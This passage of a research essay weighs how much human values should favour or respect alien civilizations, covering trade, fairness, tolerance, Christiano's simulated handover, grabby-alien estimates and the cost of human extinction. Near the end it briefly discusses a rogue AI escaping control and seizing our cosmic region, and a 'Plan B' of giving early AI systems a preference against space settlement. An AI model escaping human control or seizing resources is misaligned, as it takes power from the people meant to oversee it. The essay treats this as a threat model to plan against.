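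Existing data on whole societies is ambiguous about whether values converge. According to the World Values Survey, countries tend to shift toward secular and self-expressive values as they grow richer. But Jackson and Medvedev, in a study that Forethought cites but has not vetted, find a growing gap over the last 40 years between Western countries and the rest of the world on matters such as divorce and euthanasia. Neither trend is much evidence about the effects of reflection, because societies change for many other reasons. It would be more informative to have people reflect at length with different advisers and methods, and see whether their views converge. Having the same person start over by another route would help measure Grace's region. If one person's answers varied about as much as answers vary between people, H would have little reason to distrust other humans in particular.

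Evidence about aliens is much harder to get. AIs are the nearest substitute, but today's systems learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so their agreement with us is weak evidence about minds that developed independently. An AI that arrived at something like human ethics without learning its values from human examples would be much better evidence that aliens might do the same.

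## Trade, fairness and reciprocity as reasons to respect alien values

H may never find out how closely alien values resemble human ones. But people often go along with what others want even when they don't value it themselves. You might help a neighbour build a shed you find ugly because you'd want his help if you were building one, because he'll mend your fence in return, or simply because it's his garden. Similar reasons may apply to aliens, but some weaken or disappear if the aliens are out of reach, much weaker than us, or unwilling to treat us the same way.

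### Christiano's simulated civilization

Christiano's 2018 post about handing the universe to an AI gives an unusual argument for treating aliens as we would want them to treat us. He calls an AI a "good successor" if he would rather give it control of the world than take a 90% chance of an aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. His main candidate is a simulated alien civilization. Humans would simulate an Earth-like planet, restarting it as often as necessary, until evolution produced intelligent life and a civilization. When that civilization was slightly less advanced than ours, humans would show it the real world and hand over control. Christiano admits that the plan is implausible as a way to build AI.

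Christiano's case rests partly on the golden rule. He wants to relieve the suffering of very poor people and factory-farmed animals even though they have little to offer him, largely because he would have wanted their help if the positions were reversed. He has similar intuitions about aliens. Humans have the power to decide what happens here only because they got here first, and he thinks a "good cosmic citizen" might hand over control if using that power meant a serious risk of extinction. He would find this argument extremely compelling if the simulated aliens came from exactly the same distribution of possible civilizations as we do, but in practice there would almost certainly be differences.

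Christiano then asks what would happen if every civilization followed the plan. Each would give up its home and get a new one through some other species' simulation, and none would have to face the 10% risk. But mean civilizations could keep their own worlds and accept any that nice ones gave them. He proposes testing the simulated aliens first, and handing over control only if they would do the same for others.

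To see why the test matters, suppose 50 worlds have nice civilizations, 50 have mean ones, and simulations produce the two kinds equally often. The mean civilizations always keep their worlds and take the gamble.

| What the nice civilizations do | Worlds run by nice civilizations | Worlds run by mean ones | Worlds lost to extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep their worlds and gamble | 45 | 45 | 10 |
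| Hand over to any simulated civilization | 25 | 70 | 5 |
| Hand over only to nice ones | 50 | 45 | 5 |

Generosity without the test nearly halves the number of worlds that nice civilizations run, but with the test they do better than by gambling. So H could support the plan without caring about aliens, as long as H cares about human-like civilizations elsewhere and expects some of them to receive worlds in return. Someone who cares only about the humans of this Earth would gain nothing from it.

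The test would be hard to carry out. One commenter pointed out that the simulated aliens must also test whoever they would hand control to, since giving control to a species that would pass it on to anyone is no better than choosing a civilization at random. Each civilization therefore has to predict the others' predictions. A civilization can also completely simulate only those with less computing power than its own, so control could pass only to smaller and smaller civilizations unless the simulators relied on guesswork. Christiano thought we could learn enough from many smaller experiments on the aliens.

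The argument fits most naturally with updateless decision theory (UDT), under which an agent follows the policy that would have looked best before it learned which position it was in. Christiano thinks that even people who count only the causal effects of their actions have some reason to accept the argument, because humans might themselves be the simulated civilization under test. If they are, they get out of the simulation by showing that they would hand over control.

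### Dai's worry about counting a reason twice

Wei Dai, who first proposed updateless decision theory (UDT), asked Christiano whether the golden rule was about his values or his choice of policy. If Christiano valued aliens directly and also used UDT, he might be counting the same intuition twice, and end up too nice or too certain that he should be nice.

Suppose that H can give up something worth 1 to H in order to give aliens a benefit worth b to them. H gives the aliens' interests a weight of w. H also thinks there's a probability q that, in a matching case with the roles reversed, the aliens will choose as H does. The value to H of helping is then

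−1 + wb + q(b − w).

The last part is the benefit H would receive in the matching case, minus w times the aliens' cost. If either w or q is 0.5 and the other is 0, H should help when b is more than 2. If both are 0.5, the threshold falls to 1.25. This lower threshold is correct if H has separate reasons for w and q. But if H chose w to fit a feeling that we should treat others as we'd like them to treat us, and the reasoning behind q already explains that feeling, then w is too high.

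Christiano answered that the golden rule is an intuition that precedes detailed judgments about decision theory, metaethics and values, and any clear separation between them. Learning that decision theory captured this intuition would make it weaker evidence about his values, and vice versa, just as a wet lawn is weaker evidence of rain once you know the sprinkler was on. He added that he might endorse some forms of double counting.

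This seems a sensible answer for an anti-realist, who has to work out their values partly from such intuitions. Christiano's own examples also suggest that w shouldn't fall to zero. Many people want to help factory-farmed chickens without expecting the chickens to make a matching choice about humans.

If aliens wouldn't return the favour, q is zero, and direct concern is the only part of the golden rule that still gives us a reason to respect their values. Whether the aliens are weak matters less, because the rule is largely about how to treat those in our power. The rule barely applies to the distant galaxy, because we can't do anything for its inhabitants.

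### Fair shares

People also value fairness for its own sake. A father might leave equal shares of his estate to two daughters, even if he expects one to found a hospital and the other to buy speedboats. He thinks the second daughter's share is hers, whatever she does with it.

Soares would rather share the universe with aliens partly because of fairness, which he thinks may turn out to be a major human value. But he doesn't think a fair share has to be equal. If humans could reach three times as many resources as an alien species, giving the aliens a third of our stars would leave both sides with the same amount. Soares thinks we probably shouldn't do this, because the gain in fairness usually wouldn't make up for the other value we would lose.

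How much we'd lose by giving galaxies to aliens depends on what they would do with them. Suppose humans have three million galaxies and the aliens have one million, and a human-run galaxy is worth 1 to H. If an alien-run galaxy is worth 0.1, H loses 900,000 by giving away a million galaxies. If it's worth 0.9, H loses 100,000, and a moderate concern for fairness might justify the gift. So Soares's refusal depends heavily on his low opinion of alien control, and an easygoing person who shared his concern for fairness could be much more generous.

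It is also unclear what a fair division would be. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024) lists several ways of giving civilizations influence over shared rules, including one vote per person, one per civilization, and one per joule of free energy. A species with trillions of tiny members would prefer the first, and a single mind that spans a galaxy would prefer one of the others. Bostrom thinks we shouldn't just insist on whichever scheme appeals to us.

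A concern for fairness may be hard to restrict to our own species. Yudkowsky proposed that the programmers of a very powerful AI should have it act on the reflective values of all humanity, not just their own, partly because this would be fair. Carlsmith, in *Being nicer than Clippy*, argues that the same reasons plausibly support including AIs with quite different values, if they already share the world with us and matter morally. If we excluded them because their values differ from ours, we might have to exclude many humans too. The same reasoning applies to aliens who live alongside us.

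Fairness doesn't require the aliens to be strong or friendly. Soares would want to be fair even to the murderous ant-people he imagines. Whether fairness extends to aliens beyond our reach is less obvious. Someone who cares about how the universe as a whole is divided can be pleased that a distant species has a share, but someone who thinks fairness applies only between parties who compete or cooperate won't think it applies to two species that never meet.

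### How both sides can get most of what they want

Trade doesn't require concern for the other side. Forethought gives the example of Annie, who cares a lot about recycling, and Bob, who cares a lot about preventing litter. If Bob starts recycling in return for Annie no longer littering, both think the world is better. Such "moral trades" could be enormously valuable when one party values resources linearly and the other is easily satisfied.

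Suppose humans and aliens are about to settle the same 20 billion galaxies. The humans want one galaxy for a common-sense utopia and care very little about the rest, while the aliens want as many as possible for their lattices. Each side scores outcomes from 0 to 1 by its own standard. If they fight, each has an even chance of winning everything.

| Arrangement | Humans' score | Aliens' score |
|---|---|---|
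| Fight, and the winner takes all | 0.5 on average | 0.5 on average |
| Divide the galaxies equally | 1 | 0.5 |
| One galaxy for humans, the rest for aliens | 1 | 0.99999999995 |

The last arrangement gives both sides almost everything they want, even though humans may see no value in a lattice. Both sides do better than they would by fighting, even if one is much weaker. If the humans had only a 1% chance of winning, the aliens would average 0.99 by fighting, so they would still gain a little by giving up one galaxy. Bostrom thinks human values are easy to satisfy in this way, because we would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred.

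If both sides have linear standards, their scores add up to 1 however they divide the galaxies, so an equal division is no better for either than an even chance of winning everything, apart from the damage a war would do. They can gain much more only by finding what Forethought calls a "hybrid good", something that scores well by both standards. For example, people who value only bliss and people who value mainly wisdom could build a society that is both blissful and wise. If a lattice that also housed happy minds were 80% as good as the ideal by each standard, humans and aliens would both score 0.8 instead of 0.5. Forethought doubts that such combinations will often be possible when each side's ideal is very specific.

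People whose values are very different from ours can be better trading partners than people whose values are close to ours. Forethought imagines two people who both care most about worship but disagree about which god to worship. No act of worship will satisfy both, but either might make a deal with an environmentalist. Carlsmith's two hedonists, who want slightly different kinds of bliss, have the same problem.

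Negotiation also makes threats possible. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice can demand resources by threatening to mistreat animals. Aliens could threaten to create suffering they don't care about, and the more H cares about strangers, the more ways there are to threaten H. Forethought considers a future in which 1% of resources go to carrying out threats. If a unit of bad cancels a unit of good, the future is still worth 0.99 − 0.01, or 0.98. If a unit of bad counts a hundred times as much, the future is worth 0.99 − 1, or −0.01, which is slightly worse than nothing. Even if nobody carries out a threat, people who refuse to make threats may lose most of their resources to people who do.

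Forethought mostly imagines humans bargaining before they settle space, when they can still trade claims to galaxies that nobody has reached. Humans and aliens would probably meet much later, after each had taken a large region. Soares still expects trade at that point, because both sides would have the best technology possible, and neither could easily destroy the other. He thinks this holds even for aliens who hate us, though each side needs some way to make the other keep its promises. Trade offers much less protection to a species that has nothing we want and can't defend itself. Ordinary trade also requires contact, so it gives us no reason to serve the values of aliens we can never reach.

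Trade also gives H a reason to help the aliens get what they want, but not a reason to be glad that they have it. H might agree to leave a million galaxies to the lattice-builders and still wish the lattices didn't exist.

### Leaving other people's gardens alone

Carlsmith thinks discussions of AI too often treat a conflict of values as a contest over whose favourite pattern will fill the universe. On that view, the only difference between humans and a paperclip maximizer is that humans prefer a better pattern. Carlsmith thinks humans are also nicer, or at least should be. Part of being nice is giving some weight to what others want because they want it, though not so much that a sadist's wishes could justify torture.

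Carlsmith imagines a law-abiding, kind and cooperative group of humans who spend nearly all their own money on paperclips, which they keep in their own garages and warehouses. Most of us would find this odd, but no more our business than a neighbour's stamp collection. Carlsmith uses the term "meddling preference" for wanting to control what others do within a space that is properly theirs. A standard that ranks whole worlds will usually contain such preferences, because it takes account of what happens in everyone's space.

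H can therefore think that an alien galaxy is badly used and still have a strong reason not to take it over. Carlsmith thinks that a human who woke up among peaceful paperclip-makers should probably mostly leave them alone, provided that nobody there was suffering, even if the human had the power to turn their factories into something better. He would intervene against torture or slavery, just as we don't let parents abuse their children behind closed doors. He is open to extending this tolerance to sophisticated agents that aren't conscious, partly because aliens might have their own idea of what consciousness requires and decide that humans lack it.

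But it is less clear who should get galaxies that nobody owns yet. Carlsmith supposes that the paperclip enthusiasts prosper, break no rules, and eventually control most of the future's resources. Everyone else keeps a very large garden, but nearly all the galaxies become paperclips. He considers this a catastrophic waste, but he thinks it is very different from an invasion and more like losing a race to settle empty land. We may compete for unclaimed galaxies, but not with the kind of violence we could use against an attacker.

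Tolerance matters most when the aliens are weaker than us and within reach, since otherwise we couldn't easily interfere with them. Its practical benefits, such as avoiding wasteful conflict, depend on both sides having roughly similar power, but Carlsmith's ethical reasons for it don't. Aliens who merely dislike us keep their claim to be left alone, though we may defend ourselves if they attack. Tolerance doesn't make the aliens' galaxy better by H's standard, and Carlsmith accepts that a universe where everyone respects boundaries could still contain no love, joy or beauty.

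### Bostrom's cosmic host

Bostrom suggests that we may have reason to respect the values of aliens even if we can't reach them. He thinks there is probably a "cosmic host", meaning one or more beings whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. These might be advanced civilizations in a very large or infinite universe, the creators of a simulation we live in, or gods. The members of the host might share "cosmic norms", much as countries have the Geneva Conventions.

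Civilizations that can't communicate might still coordinate by predicting one another. Suppose humans care about preventing suffering everywhere, and a distant species wants lattices everywhere. Each could give up a little of its own region for the other's sake if it expected the other to do the same. If we lose 1 unit of value by building a small lattice, and gain 10 if the aliens prevent suffering in their region, we should build the lattice if they are at least 10 percentage points more likely to prevent the suffering when we build it than when we don't. Our choice could be evidence of what beings who reason as we do would choose, or something the aliens had predicted, but it couldn't cause them to act. People who count only the causal effects of their actions will therefore usually reject such a deal, and anyone else would need to know far more about alien minds than we do now to judge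 whether to accept it.

Bostrom also gives moral reasons to respect cosmic norms. If everyone else in a train compartment wants the window open, you may have reason to leave it open even if you're strong enough to close it. A guest should usually follow the rules of the house, including odd ones. An anti-realist who cares about being considerate can accept these reasons. But the comparison is weaker for aliens in a distant galaxy, because most of what humans do will never affect them, whereas the window affects everyone in the compartment.

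Bostrom adds that an advanced host would probably know any objective moral truths better than we do, but an anti-realist doesn't think there are any. He also suggests that cosmic norms might be part of what morality is, but an anti-realist would still have to ask whether they care about following those norms.

The biggest difficulty is that we don't know what the norms are, or whether any exist. Countless civilizations needn't all accept any of the same rules, and Bostrom considers the possibility that they act in conflict or without coordination. If norms do exist, they might protect weak species like ours, or they might mostly reflect what the strongest want. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to be much better than humans at working out what the norms are. Until someone works them out, they give H little reason to favour any particular alien's values, though they may be a reason to avoid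 using up resources irreversibly.

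## What a universe full of aliens is worth under each view

H can accept everything about fairness, trade and tolerance and still not know how good a universe full of aliens would be. The answer depends on which values H holds, and also on which of three questions we're asking:

- Is it good that aliens exist in places humans can never reach?
- How bad is it if aliens hold galaxies that humans could have used?
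- How much is lost if humans die out and aliens take over the resources humans would have had?

Someone can be delighted that a distant civilization exists and still be sorry to lose a galaxy to it, though people often conflate these two judgments.

### One number and three answers

Suppose that, by H's standard, an average human-run galaxy is worth 1, an empty one is worth 0, and an average alien-run one is worth v. If v is 0.3, each alien galaxy beyond our reach makes the universe better by 0.3, and each galaxy that aliens hold in our place makes it worse by 1 − v, or 0.7. If we were gone and aliens ended up using a share s of our resources, the universe would lose a fraction 1 − s·v of the value humans would have achieved.

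The existence of distant aliens is good if v is even slightly above zero, but losing galaxies to them is a minor loss only if v is close to 1.

Loyalty to humans lowers v directly. If H gives human welfare k times as much weight as alien welfare, v falls by a factor of k. A narrow standard lowers v only if aliens are less likely than humans to meet it, and it also makes H value most human futures less.

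In the table below, the parochial person gives alien lives no weight. Someone like Williams, who gives aliens some weight but humans more, would answer the question about distant aliens much as a cosmopolitan would. The easygoing cosmopolitan is easygoing about kind, while the easygoing parochialist is content with a wide range of human futures, including small ones.

| | Is it good that aliens exist beyond our reach? | How bad is it if they hold galaxies we could have used? | How much is lost if they replace us? |
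|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmopolitan, easygoing | Yes, very | Not very bad | A modest part, if they would use most of our resources |
| Cosmopolitan, fussy | Usually yes, but very little compared with what the galaxies could have been | Very bad, if humans would have used them much better | Nearly everything, on the same condition |
| Parochial, easygoing | It makes no difference | Hardly bad at all, once humans have enough | Everything |
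| Parochial, fussy | It makes no difference | As bad as if the galaxies stayed empty | Everything |

The middle column may be surprising. An easygoing parochialist who wants one good galaxy for humans can let aliens have the other 20 billion without much regret, while a fussy cosmopolitan minds losing each of those galaxies to aliens, even though she cares about the aliens.

### Two readings of Soares's odds

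Soares gave odds for what a random alien species would do with the region humans could otherwise have reached, but he didn't say how much each outcome was worth. The values below are invented to show how the choice of standard changes what an outcome is worth. An ideal use of the region is worth 1, and an empty region is worth 0.

| Outcome | Odds | Easygoing value | Odds × value | Fussy value | Odds × value |
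|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong utopia | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Weak utopia | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Pretty good | 40 | 0.8 | 32 | 0.001 | 0.04 |
| Conscious "meh" | 20 | 0.3 | 6 | 0.0001 | 0.002 |
| Unconscious "meh" | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weak dystopia | 5 | −0.2 | −1 | −0.001 | −0.005 |
| Total | 92 | | 38.9 | | 1.337 |
| Expected value (total ÷ 92) | | | 0.42 | | 0.015 |

The two people agree about what the aliens will probably do, yet one values the result almost 30 times as highly as the other. For the easygoing person, 82% of the expected value comes from "pretty good" futures, while for the fussy person 97% comes from the two kinds of utopia, which together have about a 2% chance of happening.

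This makes the fussy estimate very sensitive to its inputs. If we assume that aliens never produce a strong utopia, the easygoing figure stays at 0.42 and the fussy one falls from 0.015 to 0.004. The fussy estimate can also easily turn negative. If H thought a weak dystopia was worth −0.27, which is roughly as bad as a weak utopia is good, H would do slightly better by leaving the region empty. The easygoing person would have to value a weak dystopia at about −8 before preferring emptiness.

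These figures compare aliens with an ideal, but v compares them with humans. If we apply the same values to Soares's odds for humans who never build superintelligence, the human future is worth 0.79 on the easygoing standard and 0.34 on the fussy one. Dividing the alien figures by these gives a v of about 0.53 for the easygoing person and 0.04 for the fussy person.

So the fussy person's low v depends on Soares's confidence in humans as well as his doubts about aliens. If he is ten times too optimistic about both kinds of human utopia, and those futures would be merely "pretty good" instead, the fussy value of the human future falls to 0.035 and v rises to 0.42. If humans were no more likely than aliens to produce a utopia, v would be close to 1, however fussy the standard. Therefore, even if most plausible standards are fussy, as Forethought believes, it would be terrible for aliens to replace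 us only if humans are also much more likely than aliens to produce a utopia.

### What human extinction would cost

To derive the formula for replacement, suppose humans would have used R galaxies, each worth 1. If humans die out, aliens use s × R of those galaxies, each worth v, and the rest stay empty. The loss is R − s·v·R, which as a share of R is 1 − s·v. With s at 0.8, it comes to:

| Worth of alien use relative to ours (v) | Share of our future's value lost |
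|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.28 |
| 0.01 | 0.992 |
| 0 | 1 |
| −0.1 | 1.08 |

In the last row, the aliens do harm that humans would have prevented by keeping them out, so the loss from extinction is greater than the whole value of the human future. The values of v we derived from Soares's odds give losses of 0.57 for the easygoing person and 0.97 for the fussy one.

The number of aliens nearby matters only to someone with a fairly high v. If v is 0.9, raising s from 0 to 0.8 cuts the loss from 1 to 0.28. If v is 0.01, the same change cuts the loss by less than 1%, so a parochial person can decide how bad extinction would be without knowing how many aliens are nearby.

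The formula leaves out the deaths of everyone alive at the time, which would be a catastrophe on any of the four views. It also leaves out attachment to the human lineage. Someone who shares Cohen's or Scheffler's attachment would add a term, a, for the loss of that lineage, to get 1 + a − s·v, and could regard extinction as a great loss even if the aliens were as good as us. The formula treats value as linear, and it makes no sense if H expects human-run galaxies to be worse than empty ones. Besides aliens, Brauner and Grosse-Holz consider two other possible replacements, another animal species from Earth and an uncontrolled AI, and think that settlement by any of the three may be worse than settlement by our descendants.

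The cause of extinction matters too, because some catastrophes would keep aliens out. The forum post *Alien colonization of Earth’s impact the the relative importance* argues that a rogue AI would probably keep our region for itself, whereas a biotechnology disaster would leave it open. If the AI does nothing of value, the loss is 1 instead of 1 − s·v. A commenter who put s at about 0.7 and v at 1 calculated that preventing such an AI would be roughly three times as good (1 divided by 0.3) as preventing an extinction that left space open. With the fussy v of 0.04, the ratio is only about 1.03. Another commenter doubted that every AI catastrophe would produce an AI that expands and shuts others out, and wouldn't put more than 90% on any such prediction.

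### How far away are they?

Estimates of s start from how common expanding civilizations are. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, model "loud" aliens, who expand fast, last long and visibly change the regions they control. Their argument starts from the puzzle that humans seem to have appeared strangely early. If life has to pass n hard steps to reach our level, the chance that it does so on a given planet within time T grows as T<sup>n</sup>. Their middle estimate for n is 6, so a planet that stayed habitable ten times as long as Earth would have a million times the chance. About 95% of stars last longer than the Sun, so unless their planets are mostly unsuitable, nearly all advanced life should appear long after today.

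Loud aliens would explain this, because if they will soon fill the universe, any species that sees an empty sky has to appear before they arrive. We don't see them yet because they expand at a large fraction of the speed of light, so they arrive not long after their light does. Hanson and colleagues estimate that loud aliens already control 40–50% of the universe's volume, that each civilization will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and that we could meet them in 200 million to 2 billion years. At the galaxy density they assume, a territory of that size is roughly 0.4 to 2.5 billion light-years across. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of ways to look for alien technology, similarly puts the distance to such civilizations at around a billion light-years, following a model by S. Jay Olson.

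Tristan Cook extended the model and found that the result depends on how we reason from our own existence. *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* (2022) compares two principles. Under the self-indication assumption, we reason as if we were picked at random from all possible observers, which favours hypotheses with more beings like us. Under the self-sampling assumption, we reason as if we were picked from the actual observers in some group, which favours hypotheses that make us typical of that group. With the same moderate prior, the full report, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, gives a probability that we are alone in the observable universe of less than 0.1% on the self-indication assumption, and 85% on the self-sampling assumption if the group is observers in civilizations like ours. Cook thinks Hanson and colleagues implicitly use the latter, so he rejects their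 conclusion, though he would accept it if he were sure that planets around long-lived stars can support advanced life.

Cook describes two sample worlds that fit the evidence well:

| | Crowded world | Sparse world |
|---|---|---|
| Expanding civilizations per volume the size of the observable universe | 7,000 | 150 |
| Average spacing (calculated from the row above) | About 4 billion light-years | About 14 billion light-years |
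| Median time until we could see one | 1.5 billion years | 20 billion years |
| Earth's share of the region it could affect | 0.1% | 31% |

In the crowded world, the value of the region we could affect depends mostly on aliens, whatever we do. If they hold 99.9% of it and we hold the rest, their galaxies would together be worth about 40 times as much as ours, even to the fussy person with a v of 0.04.

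These models concern civilizations that expand. Baak and Snoek (2026), in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, ask whether there are other civilizations that merely send out detectable signals. They treat humanity's existence as evidence, so they reject any theory that predicts far fewer than one such civilization in the observable universe. This lowers the share of their estimates in which we are alone in the observable universe from 26% to 2.4%, but the share in which we are alone in our galaxy falls only from 48% to 32%. Using our existence as evidence in this way is controversial, because many people think that observers were bound to find themselves on a planet with life, however rare life is.

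The lack of visible aliens also may not be strong evidence that they are far away. An infrared survey found no galaxy whose inhabitants were obviously using most of its starlight. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) accepts that loud galaxy-wide civilizations are rare or absent, but argues that machines could spread without producing so much waste heat. If so, expanding aliens could be closer than the models suggest.

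### Riché's hypotheses

Riché's series on space-faring civilizations puts these estimates to use. Riché's *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* (2025), the introduction to the series, sets out three hypotheses, which translate easily into s and v:

- **Civ-Saturation:** space-faring civilizations will claim most of the resources humanity would have used, whether or not humanity ever settles space (s is close to 1).
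- **Civ-Similarity:** humanity's descendants would produce about as much value per unit of resources as other space-faring civilizations (v is close to 1).
- **Existence Neutrality:** both of these are true, so it matters little whether humanity settles space compared with how well it does so (1 − s·v is close to 0).

The 84% figure for s comes from Riché's *Other civilizations would claim 84% of our cosmic resources* (2025). Riché measured areas on Cook's published graphs and found that about 16% of humanity's resources would go unused if humanity never claimed them. A more conservative model by Lukas Finnveden gives 64%. In that model, humanity would get about 5% of the reachable universe, and 36% of that share would stay empty without humanity.

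Both figures are based on evidential decision theory, under which your choice counts partly as evidence about what others like you will choose. In a large enough universe there are exact copies of you, and they will choose as you do. To see why this affects s, suppose H thinks two worlds are equally likely. In the first, civilizations are so rare that only one copy of Earth exists, and it can claim 100 units of resources that no one else would use. In the second, there are 50 copies of Earth that can each claim 5 units, and aliens would recover 80% of those units if the humans died out.

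If H counts only what this Earth does, the second world has 5 of the 105 units at stake, so H should act as if s were about 0.04. If H also counts the copies, the second world has 250 of the 350 units, and H should act as if s were 0.57. Under causal decision theory, which ignores the copies, Riché finds the saturation hypothesis "mostly incorrect", with s likely below 50% on Cook's model and below 1% on Finnveden's.

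H's values also affect the bet. On Cook's analysis, someone who counts copies and wants the greatest total welfare should act as if there is only a 0.2% chance that humanity is alone. If they want the highest average welfare instead, they should act as if the chance is 89%, because their choices affect the average more in a universe with few other people. But these figures are for deciding what to do. Someone estimating how good the universe is should use ordinary probabilities, and 84% may then be much too high.

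Riché notes that the 84% figure could be corrected up or down. He guesses that it would fall to about 79% after accounting for stars that burn out while the aliens are on their way. But Earth should stay habitable for another one or two billion years, so another species from Earth might settle space after we are gone. MacAskill, whom Riché quotes in his introduction, wrote in 2023 that one could reasonably put 90% on aliens settling the systems we would have settled, and expect them to create similar value. The philosopher Toby Ord replied that he thinks it more likely that we are alone in the affectable universe.

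### Does anti-realism favour human descendants?

For v, Riché starts by assuming that humanity is typical, which he calls the principle of mediocrity. He lists counterarguments without endorsing them. One, from anti-realism, is that if there is no moral truth for everyone to converge on, humans are more likely than aliens to carry out the values a human judge holds. Finnveden made this argument in 2019 but was unsure how strong it was, because values might converge somewhat anyway.

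The argument is a good objection to mediocrity. Even if we know nothing about aliens, we know that we are judging by human standards. Humans might be an average species and still do better than average by those standards, because the standards came from humans. Similarly, a person who knows nothing about the world's languages should still expect to understand their native one better than a language picked at random.

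But the argument may not lower v by much. Riché says the similarity hypothesis would fail if we care only about our own precise values, aliens' values are much more varied than humans', and we succeed in getting our descendants to act on ours. An easygoing anti-realist doesn't meet the first condition, while a fussy one does but may doubt the third, since other humans might also end up with different values after reflection. A human who cares about happiness of any kind also has less reason to expect an advantage from human control than one who cares about humour and music. Anti-realism therefore gives H some reason to prefer human descendants, and H's other values determine how strong that reason is.

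A reader raised a different objection, that we can influence what humans do with the future but not what aliens do. Riché answered that his hypothesis compares the expected value of what humans and aliens would produce, not how much difference we can make. The objection still matters for decisions, because if our efforts doubled the value of the human future, v would halve.

### Parfit, Singer and aliens

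Derek Parfit compared peace with a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity and one that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war, because only the larger war destroys the whole human future. Maxwell Tabarrok argued in 2022 that this changes if we combine Parfit's concern for the future with Singer's wide moral circle and then discover intelligent aliens nearby. Other civilizations would probably take our place if we died out. The future would then go well whether or not humanity survived, so the deaths of the first 99% would be a larger loss than the deaths of the last 1%.

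We can check this with the extinction formula. Let P be the value of the lives of everyone alive now, and F the value of the human future that the survivors could rebuild. The smaller war destroys 0.99P. Going from there to extinction destroys another 0.01P + F × (1 − s·v). The first loss is larger only if F × (1 − s·v) is less than 0.98P. If F is just 1,000 times P, s·v has to exceed 0.999, and anyone who cares about settling galaxies will think F is vastly larger than that. One of Tabarrok's critics made essentially this point, arguing that what humanity could achieve in our own solar system would still completely dwarf what it achieves now.

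A defender replied that the useful comparison is between preventing extinction and other ways of improving the future. If these are close in value, a tenfold change could reverse their ranking. This is fair, but weaker than Tabarrok's claim. Riché accepts that aliens reduce the value of preventing extinction by at most one order of magnitude. With s at 0.84 and v at 1, the reduction is about sixfold.

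Tabarrok also concluded that people with wide moral circles should become more willing to take risks. Suppose a cautious plan guarantees a future worth 0.5, while a bold plan has a 40% chance of a future worth 1 and a 60% chance of extinction. With no aliens, the bold plan is worth 0.4 and H should be cautious. If aliens would make our resources worth v = 0.4 after we were gone, the bold plan is worth 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.64, which is more than the cautious plan. This reasoning is dangerous if v turns out to be low, because we would not be around to correct the mistake.

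Other critics questioned whether aliens could replace us. Some expected humans to do better by human standards. One reader replied that if values are arbitrary, our own descendants will also have abandoned ours after a few billion years. Another critic suggested that each species might have experiences that no other species could have. If H values variety, H would lose something if humans disappeared from a universe of a thousand alien civilizations, even if each of those civilizations was as good as ours. The same preference would make H glad that the aliens exist, so it fits a cosmopolitan better than a parochialist.

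### Which choices change

The four views differ most about whether to work on keeping humanity alive or on making its future better. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and H can either raise this to 81% or make the future 1% better if humanity survives. As a share of the value of the human future, the first option is worth 0.01 × (1 − s·v) and the second is worth 0.8 × 0.01, or 0.008. For a strict parochialist, s·v is 0, so the first option is worth 0.01, which is more than the second. If s·v is 0.72, as in the top row of the extinction table, the first option is worth only 0.0028, which is much less than the second. The two are equal when s·v is 0.2.

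With the fussy cosmopolitan's v of 0.04, ensuring survival would be worth slightly more than improving the future. But a fussy person of either kind usually thinks the future could be many times better than it is likely to be. If the same effort could make the future 10% better instead of 1%, improvement would be worth more on all four views. An easygoing parochialist would doubt that so much improvement is possible, so they would favor survival most strongly.

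The views also disagree about what a badly made AI should do. Riché suggests a "Plan B" for AI safety, in which developers give early systems a preference against settling space, so that if one escapes control, it leaves the galaxies to others. The plan appeals to an easygoing cosmopolitan, but a parochialist would find it nearly pointless unless it also made the AI less dangerous to humans. A fussy cosmopolitan would see a little value in it, and anyone who expects aliens to create more misery than happiness might prefer an AI that took the region and left it empty.

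Other choices are the same under all four views. For example, none of them gives us a reason to hurry into space. Cook calculates that if humanity expanded at half the speed of light, waiting a century would reduce the volume it could reach by about 0.0000019%, or some 380 galaxies out of 20 billion. Even under the fussiest linear standard, the delay is worthwhile if it improves our chances of a good future by more than two millionths of a percentage point.

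None of these views calls for defences against aliens now, either. Cook finds a negligible chance that an expanding civilization will reach us or come into view in the next 1,000 years, even on the assumptions that make aliens most common. Our actions before then could still matter if we build AI systems whose values or commitments become permanent. Cook thinks altruists may be able to influence the design of these systems to make a destructive conflict with aliens less likely. Cosmopolitans would want this for the sake of both sides, and parochialists would want it because humans could lose.
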